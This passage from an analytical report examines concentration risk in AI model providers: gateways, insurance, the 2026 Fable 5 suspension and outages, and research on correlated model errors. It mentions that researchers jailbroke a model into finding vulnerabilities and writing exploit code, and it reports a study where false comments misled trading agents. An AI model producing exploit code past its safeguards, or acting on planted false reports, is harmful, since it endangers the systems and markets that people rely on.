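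A gateway reduces dependence on each provider, but every request then depends on the gateway. In the earlier example, three independent providers were all down at once for only 32 seconds a year. Sending every request through a gateway that is down 0.1% of the time would raise total downtime to about 8.8 hours a year, as much as if a tenth of each provider's downtime had a shared cause.

Security can be a bigger problem than downtime. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives developers a common way to call models from many providers. Such a gateway typically holds a customer's access keys for every provider the customer uses. Anyone who takes control of the gateway may be able to copy all the keys, and the customer then has to replace those for its backup providers as well as its usual one. This can happen even when the providers are independent of each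 other and working normally.

Companies can also run LiteLLM on their own machines, so thousands of separate installations can share one source of updates, as with CrowdStrike. Companies can limit the damage by delaying non-urgent updates, putting strict spending and access limits on the gateway's keys, and storing a separate key for at least one provider where the gateway cannot reach it. If they have also tested a direct connection to that provider, the gateway is no longer a single point of failure.

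### Why insurers struggle to price it

Insurers could give businesses a reason to rely less on the same few model providers by charging companies less if they have a working backup. To set that price, an insurer would need to know how likely a large provider is to fail and how many policyholders would claim at once.

An example with invented figures shows why simultaneous claims are expensive to insure. An insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. Expected claims are $10 million. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If every loss comes from the same provider's failure, expected claims are still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of having to pay $1 billion. If it holds that much in reserve and its investors want an 8% annual return on it, the reserve costs $80 million a year,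 eight times the expected claims.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions for insuring a risk, one of which is that losses are independent. It compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concludes that dependence on a few models is the clearest new problem, because one failure could produce claims from many policyholders at once. The comparison uses insurers' public statements, so it doesn't show which claims insurers would pay. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon similarly says that an insurer may be able to absorb one customer's very large loss but cannot readily price a provider's mistake that affects many customers.

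Insurers also struggle to tell how exposed they are. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. They argue that most of the resulting risk falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Several of them work for companies that sell insurance, including cover for AI, and would benefit from demand for separate AI policies. Even so, an insurer that doesn't know which policyholders use AI can't know which of them use the same model through Salesforce.

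Insurers can learn little from past claims because AI agents are changing quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would make it eight times as long after a year. A claim from last year might involve a customer-service chatbot, while this year's agents may be able to make payments or change software. Insurers could use tests of current systems instead, but a test of one company's agent would not show how often the company's model provider fails.

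For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the failure of an upstream model provider. A business with such a policy could claim if its own agent made an expensive mistake, but not if its provider's failure stopped thousands of businesses on the same day. The business would also be unlikely to get a discount for keeping a second provider as a backup, because the insurer wouldn't cover the losses that the backup prevents.

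## What happened when access was cut in 2026

Insurers have little relevant loss data to learn from, but customers lost access to major AI models several times in 2026. Those interruptions test the two claims more directly than market shares do. In June, a government order cut off access to Anthropic's two most capable models for almost three weeks. In September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. In a longer dispute, the Pentagon turned against a supplier whose models were working normally.

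### The June suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that, three days after the release, the company received an export-control directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

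The order didn't mention American users, but they lost the models too. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers now need to consider whether they should have real-time nationality checks. With these checks, a future order would disrupt fewer people, but it might also be easier for a government to issue, since its own citizens would hardly notice.

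The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared hostile actors could do the same, Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

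Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, every model could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic had a stake in the results, so they deserve some caution. But if they are right, the weakness that triggered the order was common to many models, and the government could have issued a similar order to any US provider.

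| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | The directive arrives, and Anthropic disables both |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services |

Most customers went without Fable 5 for about 19 days. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the model would return the next day, and confirmed in an update on 1 July that access was back, so the 18 June date given on some websites is wrong. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer, because Anthropic restored its own services first.

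Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but few of them can have come to depend on it after three days. Security teams probably lost more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in the month. On 14 June more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers could make full use of such models. Those companies lost part of their head start on attackers, a real loss but one that is hard to measure.

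Customers doing ordinary work had good substitutes. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 was a single point of failure for customers who could go back to an earlier model. Substitutes were scarcer for anyone who needed the latest capabilities. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate models and mostly separate staff and software, but the US government has power over both companies.

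To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. When that happens, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic describes the industry standard it wants to develop as voluntary, but after June a developer would be taking a considerable risk by releasing a frontier model without asking the government first.

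Published reliability figures don't reflect the suspension. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.36% uptime for its website, claude.ai, over the 90 days to 26 August, which include the whole suspension. If the company had counted the 19 days without its best models as downtime, the figure would have been about 79%. A customer comparing providers by uptime would learn how often their equipment fails, but not how likely another order like this one is.

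### The September outages

On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the best-known AI services had trouble at once. Pulsetic and IsDown, which monitor other companies' status pages, keep copies of the updates, and WIRED collected times from the companies. Together they give this sequence, in UTC, which was seven hours ahead of California:

| Service | Began | Ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
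| Claude | About 13:25 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, or as late as 16:55 | A routing error |

The ChatGPT disruption has two end times because OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had put a fix in place at 15:17, while Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows that it did not close the incident until 16:55. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) also mentions a second period of errors. All three services were therefore disrupted at the same time for at least 34 minutes and at most about an hour and a half.

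None of them failed completely for everyone. OpenAI said its error had shut out some users. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) preserves Anthropic's list of models with errors, which included both versions of Fable and Mythos then in use, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. The smaller Sonnet and Haiku models were not on the list, although Sonnet 5 had a separate fault earlier that morning that lasted about 20 minutes (IsDown, 2026). Some Gemini users complained, but Google never reported an outage, according to Schoon's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (2026).

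Whether a customer kept service depended on which backup it had chosen. One that used Claude and kept ChatGPT in reserve had a working substitute for about an hour and a quarter before ChatGPT had trouble too. One with Gemini in reserve may have had no gap. Falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 had worked in June, when the problem was an order that named particular models. It failed in September because both models had errors at the same time, and Opus 4.8 had still not recovered by 15:25, though Fable had.

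No company has said that the three outages had a common cause. There are three main candidates, and more than one could be right.

**Shared infrastructure.** The strongest documented link is between Claude and Grok. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners". SpaceXAI did not name these partners, but Anthropic rents the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre near Memphis. *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) says Anthropic planned to use the centre's more than 220,000 Nvidia processors to answer requests from Claude Pro and Max subscribers. The first reports of trouble at the two services came within minutes of each other.

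Two details fit the suspected link less well, though both have possible explanations. Claude's API had errors too, not just its subscription products, but losing one data centre can overload the others. Claude also recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, but Anthropic could have moved work to its other suppliers while Memphis was still down. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED, so the link is a reasonable suspicion but unconfirmed.

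A problem in Memphis would not obviously explain ChatGPT's disruption, since SpaceX is not among OpenAI's known suppliers of computing power. A failure at a cloud company or content delivery network serving all three could have disrupted them, but Cloudflare, Amazon and Microsoft reported no outages that day. Such a failure did occur on 23 July, when, according to OpenAI (2026), botched network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT and its API for nearly seven hours. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defences against traffic floods disrupted the network again.

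**Users moving from one service to the next.** Some people on X suggested that users shut out of Grok and Claude had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, ITPro reported. This fits the order of events, because ChatGPT failed last, and it is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because a routing error does more damage when traffic is heavy. But a routing error can be enough by itself. On 14 July a configuration change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to too little of its capacity, making the site unreliable for about 40 minutes, and OpenAI (2026) attributed that incident to the change alone. The failure that followed the Grok and Claude outages also began at 10:43 a.m. in New York, when traffic tends to climb anyway. Hourly request counts from the three companies would show whether users moved in large numbers.

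Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it was unusual for all three services to go down at once. How unusual this is depends on what counts as an outage.

### How often would three services fail together by chance?

A rough estimate requires assuming that ChatGPT and Grok are down as often as Claude, that the services fail independently, and that every outage lasts three hours. The first assumption is a guess, and the third is close to how long Claude and Grok were down that morning.

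An uptime of 99.36% means that claude.ai is down 0.64% of the time. If all three are, the time they spend down together is

0.0064 × 0.0064 × 0.0064 × 8,760 hours a year ≈ 0.0023 hours, or about 8 seconds a year

When three outages of equal length happen to overlap, the period common to all three averages a third of that length, which is one hour here. An average of 0.0023 hours (about 8 seconds) a year therefore means one such overlap about every 440 years.

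The result depends heavily on the downtime assumed, because the calculation cubes it. Anthropic (2026) gave claude.ai's uptime as 98.82% for the 90 days to 10 June. Using that figure nearly doubles the downtime and makes the overlap about six times as frequent.

Uptime is probably the wrong measure for this event. Anthropic's status page lists incidents totalling about 20 hours between 12 and 25 August, or 6% of that period, but an uptime of 99.36% allows only about 14 hours of downtime in 90 days. The uptime figure must therefore leave out much of the time when only some models or requests were failing, as happened in the September incidents.

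| What counts as down | Share of time | All three, per year | One overlap every |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai's uptime to 26 August | 0.64% | 8 seconds | 440 years |
| claude.ai's uptime to 10 June | 1.18% | 52 seconds | 70 years |
| Any listed Claude incident, 12–25 August | 6% | 1.9 hours | 6 months |

The last row is probably an exaggeration. Many of those incidents were too small for journalists to notice, and Grok may have fewer of them. IsDown counted 24 incidents at Anthropic in January 2026 and none at xAI (the name of Grok's developer at the time). But companies differ in how readily they report problems.

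Other simplifications make the estimates too low. Outages cluster in time. OpenAI had four incidents in four days in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). Many also begin during the American working day, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes. If every outage fell within the same eight hours of the day, triple overlaps would be nine times as frequent, even with no connection between the companies. A simultaneous failure of any three of the four big services, including Gemini, would have attracted the same attention, and counting all these combinations multiplies the frequency by about four.

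Coincidence is therefore hard to believe as an explanation for three severe outages, but quite believable for three partial ones. A shared fault plus one unrelated outage would require less luck than three unrelated outages of either kind. If the Memphis outage caused both Claude's trouble and Grok's, which together lasted about two and three-quarter hours, the chance that an unrelated ChatGPT outage would overlap with that period is about 1% using the August uptime figure and about 11% using the incident list. This calculation applies the common-cause formula, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic and SpaceXAI shared the fault, which only those two companies can confirm.

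In Memphis, one company can also deliberately withdraw another's computing capacity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Elon Musk as reserving the right to reclaim the computers if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison presumes that Musk would decide what that means. Either a power fault in Memphis or a decision by Musk could cut part of Anthropic's capacity, and the same spare capacity elsewhere would protect businesses that use Claude against both.

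### The Pentagon's designation

In June a government stopped a company from supplying its customers. Earlier in 2026 the Department of Defense, acting as a customer, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over conditions of use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department refused to accept any restrictions.

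The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

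The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The same concern applies to any hosted model, and an army that relied on one during a war would have good reason to ask who else could alter it. Replacing Anthropic with another hosted provider would only change who has that ability, unless the contract or the technical arrangements removed it. Running a model on the department's own computers would do more to address the concern.

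The designation also makes the department less resilient, because it removes one of a small number of frontier developers from its possible backups. If the remaining suppliers had problems like those on the morning of 3 September, the department would have fewer alternatives. How much that matters depends on which tasks used Claude and how quickly other models took them over, but public accounts of the dispute mostly cover the legal issues.

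### The missing record of losses

In all three cases, companies published when their services failed, but hardly anyone published what stopped as a result. Duke IT's *AI* (2026) is a rare record from a customer, a notice to Duke University staff and students on 3 September about problems with applications that rely on OpenAI's models. The IT office marked the issue resolved at 18:33 UTC, more than three hours after OpenAI's fix. Even this notice doesn't include how many people were waiting or what they did instead.

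User complaints are a poor measure of the disruption. Pulsetic's reports peaked at 185 an hour for Claude and 11 an hour for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT has far more users. These numbers mostly reflect who uses Pulsetic. WIRED and Xinhua list the chatbots and programming tools that failed, but neither names a hospital, bank or emergency service that had to stop work. Such organizations may have had fallbacks, or may not yet depend on these models for anything urgent. They may also have had trouble and kept it private, since a business with no fallback has a strong reason not to disclose it.

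Among the businesses whose spending Ramp tracks, a larger share paid Anthropic in October than before the June suspension, so the order did not drive customers away for long. That fits the view that customers found the suspension tolerable. It also means that more businesses would lose access if a similar order covered all of Anthropic's models, which the June order did not.

Gateway logs are probably the best evidence. They could show what share of Claude requests moved to another model on 3 September, how long that took, how many requests failed, and whether the substitutes slowed down as everyone else's traffic arrived. If most requests moved within minutes, that would weaken the centralising claim.

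## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Switching to another provider's model restores service during an outage, but it protects against wrong answers only if the two models make different mistakes. Software engineers ran into the problem of shared errors decades before language models existed.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people separately write a program for the same task, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

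Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked separately from a specification that an earlier experiment had helped remove ambiguities from. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

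The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

In the published counts, a single program failed about 700 times in the million tests, on average. With three programs picked at random, two or more would have failed together about 37 times, so voting would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. But if the programs had failed independently, there would have been only about one such failure, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk more than thirtyfold.

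Programmers at both universities made the shared mistakes, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not once a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, considered only one of the two angles that would show it. The programmers gave similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest. Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and testing may catch one-off slips more easily than common misunderstandings, in which case the surviving faults are the most likely to be shared.

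The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail, and that nobody should simply assume independence.

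Cost used to limit the method, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if the same model writes every version, the result may be closer to one programmer writing 27 versions than to Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers each writing one.

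### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

Shared errors can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

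Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm (the figures are invented). Each firm's own evaluator ranks them correctly 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it puts the best candidate last, in the order 5, 0, 10. The algorithm makes the same mistake 6% of the time.

| Who uses the algorithm | Average value of firm 1's hire | Average value of firm 2's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 7.30 | 7.30 |
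| Only firm 1 | 7.79 | 7.09 |
| Both firms | 7.20 | 7.20 |

Each firm gains by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does. Adopting it raises a firm's average from 7.30 to 7.79 if its rival hasn't adopted it, and from 7.09 to 7.20 if its rival has. So both adopt it, and both end up at 7.20, below the 7.30 they started with.

The algorithm makes fewer mistakes than a firm's own evaluator, but the loss comes from the second firm to choose. When the first firm mistakenly hires the candidate worth 5, the one worth 10 is still available. A second firm with its own evaluator spots this 80% of the time, while one using the same algorithm follows the same faulty ranking and always hires the candidate worth 0.

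In this example, the trap exists only if the algorithm's error rate is between 4% and about 7.7%. Both firms do better by sharing the algorithm if the rate is lower, and if it is higher, a firm whose rival has adopted the algorithm does better to keep its own evaluator.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any accuracy of the firms' own evaluators, some more accurate algorithm creates the trap if two conditions hold:

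1. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either is still better on average than the second choice in the same ranking.
2. The firm that chooses second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

One standard model of ranking errors always meets both conditions. Other models meet them only for some groups of candidates, and in one of those models sharing has no effect.

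The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551, and in another case the total falls by about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) gives a limit for cases where no hire has negative value and every source of advice is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. Even in the worst case, firms that choose selfishly then lose at most half of the best achievable total, though that would be a large loss.

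The mechanism also applies only when firms compete for the same things. Two hospitals that use the same model to summarise their own patients' notes take nothing from each other, so this result is no reason for them to use different models.

### How alike the errors are

The hiring example assumes that firms with different tools make independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) checked this for more than 350 models, mostly using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

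| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In a well-designed exam, two students who had never met would also give the same wrong answer to more than a third of the questions they both missed. The gap between the last two columns therefore overstates how much the models have in common, since the questions themselves cause some of the agreement. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their measure.

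Differences between pairs of models are more informative, since every pair on a leaderboard faced the same questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Sharing an architecture, or basic design, added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Agreement was also about 14 points higher on HELM, and 5 points higher on Hugging Face, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

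Choosing another company's model therefore helps a little, but models from different companies can still make nearly the same mistakes. A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

It isn't clear why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data. Or, as with Knight and Leveson's programs, improvement may first remove the errors particular to one model, leaving errors on questions that are hard for every model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tried to separate these explanations by adjusting for question difficulty, and the correlation between frontier models' errors hardly changed. But it measured difficulty by how well small open-weight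 models did, which may be a poor guide to which questions are hard for frontier models.

### Fewer shared errors, but a weaker check

A high correlation between two models' errors doesn't mean that they often fail together, because they may rarely fail at all. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects the two. If the models are wrong a fraction p₁ and p₂ of the time, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

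both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Hossain and colleagues provide figures for the formula. They asked models to judge which of two answers was better, a job that developers increasingly give to AI. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The table compares them with five small open-weight models on the same 400 questions. The last two rows are calculated with the formula.

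| | Small open-weight models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Each model wrong | 34% | 8% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Two models both wrong | 16% | 5% |
| Share of one model's errors that another also makes | 47% | 60% |

Switching from the small models to the frontier ones would cut shared mistakes by about two-thirds. But a second frontier model would catch only 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 53% for the small models. The hopeful and worried readings of these correlations are therefore both right, but they apply to different uses of a second model.

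Frontier models aren't guaranteed to be more accurate either. On 300 questions about which answer was safer, they were wrong 29% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. By the same formula, two of them would both be wrong on about 21% of questions, compared with 19% for the small models.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families did little to reduce the number of errors they shared. In one test on 15 open-weight models, it lowered the correlation between models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly. The models' accuracy affected the number of shared errors more than their family did.

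Adding more models to a panel soon stops helping if they tend to make the same mistakes. A panel of *n* models whose errors have an average correlation ρ is equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6.

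Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those 17. That rate is about 2.5 times what the correlations between pairs would predict, though the exact figure is uncertain because it is based on so few problems.

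The correlation can be higher still when models predict events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the questions.

### Rejected by everyone

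Shared errors may fall on the same people each time. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "outcome homogenisation" for particular people or groups getting the same result from many separate decision-makers. The paper proposes that this becomes more likely when the decision-makers share components such as models or training data.

Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject one creditworthy applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model in the same way, all three reject the same one in ten. Each bank's error rate is 10% in both cases, so a regulator that audited the banks one at a time would see no difference.

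Kim and colleagues simulated hiring using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If all 20 had used one model for the same job, 75% would have got none, so using different models spread interviews more widely. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% would have got none. The 20% isn't a measure of error, though, because some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and good evaluators should agree about that.

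A second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, was more favourable to shared models. Hired applicants got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. People who could send only a few applications were also at less of a disadvantage. But firms did worst with a single model, which often passed over the applicants humans had rated highest. They did best with the newest model from each AI company. These models made more similar errors than a random mixture of models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed that.

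### Trading agents that read the same news

Markets can turn shared errors into losses for people who don't use AI. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated trading in one asset, whose true value rose from $100 to $120 and then fell to $90. Some traders were AI agents that could see an estimate of the true value. The rest were "noise traders", simple programs that bought and sold at random. The study replaced more and more noise traders with agents and measured how far the price strayed from the true value.

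When the agents had accurate information, the price moved closer to the true value as their share of the market grew. They all reacted to the same information in the same way, which helped because the information was right.

Every agent then received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. The average pricing error in a market of only agents was now five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. With neutral comments, all three models had always traded in the right direction.

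Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures. They base this on a separate test in which seven models responded to 64 trading scenarios. They removed each model's reaction to the gap between price and value, then compared the models' remaining behaviour. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference.

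That is weak evidence about whether sharing a provider matters. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and the paper lists two models from each of four companies, so only about three of those pairs can have shared a provider. A test that small could easily miss a real effect, and Kim and colleagues found one in much larger samples. The market simulations can't settle the question either, because each used a single family of models. The researchers estimate that averaging the decisions of many models would remove about half of the variation that the agents' reaction to the price gap didn't explain.

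The size of the pricing error also depends on the comparison. Noise traders don't read comments, so false ones can't mislead them. Human investors who saw eight unanimous reports might have made the same mistake as the agents. The experiment also used one asset and three runs per setting. In a real market, some traders would probably notice the mispricing and bet against it.

The simulation better supports the narrower conclusion that agents will make the same mistake if they all believe the same false report. In the researchers' mathematical model, mixing providers removes the errors that come from shared training but not those from shared information. A bank worried about shared errors should therefore look at where its agents get their news as well as who makes them.

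### When sharing a model is better

One repair can fix a shared model's wrong answers for everyone, just as it can end an outage. If one of a thousand clinics discovers that the hosted model they all use converts a drug dose wrongly, the provider can correct it for all of them. But a shared mistake may take longer to find, because clinics that compared their answers would all have the same wrong answer.

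Correlated errors matter when one model checks another's work, when people need a second chance after a wrong decision, or when many errors at once do more harm than the same number spread over time. In other cases the harm from errors simply adds up, as it does when shops translate product descriptions, and each user does best with the most accurate model it can afford.

### Testing two models for shared errors

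Buyers can compare models on their own cases instead of relying on leaderboards. Suppose a clinic uses model A to mark patients' messages as urgent or not, and is considering B and C as a second model. Its staff take 500 past messages and agree on the right answers themselves rather than leaving this to another model, because Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marks wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. The clinic then runs each model separately on the messages, with the instructions it would use in practice.

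In this invented example, A gets 40 messages wrong.

| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Messages it gets wrong | 50 | 75 |
| Messages that it and A both get wrong | 24 | 18 |
| Number expected if errors were independent | 4 | 6 |
| A's errors that it would expose by disagreeing | 16 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| All disagreements with A | 42 | 79 |

B is the better backup for the clinic when A is down because it makes fewer mistakes than C. C would expose more of A's errors than B would if the clinic used it as a check, but staff would have to review nearly twice as many disagreements.

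Hossain and colleagues' results imply a worse version of the same trade-off. The errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. If frontier models have the average accuracy of the six tested, a small model would expose about 57% of a frontier model's errors, compared with 52% for a frontier model from another provider. But the small model would also wrongly disagree on 29% of all questions, compared with 6% for the other frontier model.

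A buyer should check each shared error before drawing conclusions, because if the staff's answer to a message is wrong, two models that answer correctly will both be marked wrong. Five wrong staff answers among the 500 could account for five of the 24 errors that A and B seem to share.

The clinic also needs a large sample. With only 40 errors by A, the estimated share of them that another model exposes could be off by about 15 percentage points either way, so B and C might really be equally good checks. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 370 errors, or roughly 4,600 messages. The clinic could use fewer messages if it chose difficult ones, but the error rates would then no longer apply to ordinary messages.

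The clinic can use Chen's method to check whether combining all three models is worthwhile, by counting the messages that every model gets wrong. If there are 15, no method of choosing among the models' answers can be right more than 97% of the time. Model A alone is right 92% of the time, so the clinic could gain at most 5 percentage points. Chen found that methods for choosing the best model for each question captured almost none of the possible gain.

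Buyers who have no agreed answers to test models against can shortlist models that write differently, using only the models' responses to ordinary prompts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* measured similarity by how well a computer could compress two models' responses together. Groups of five dissimilar models gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups.

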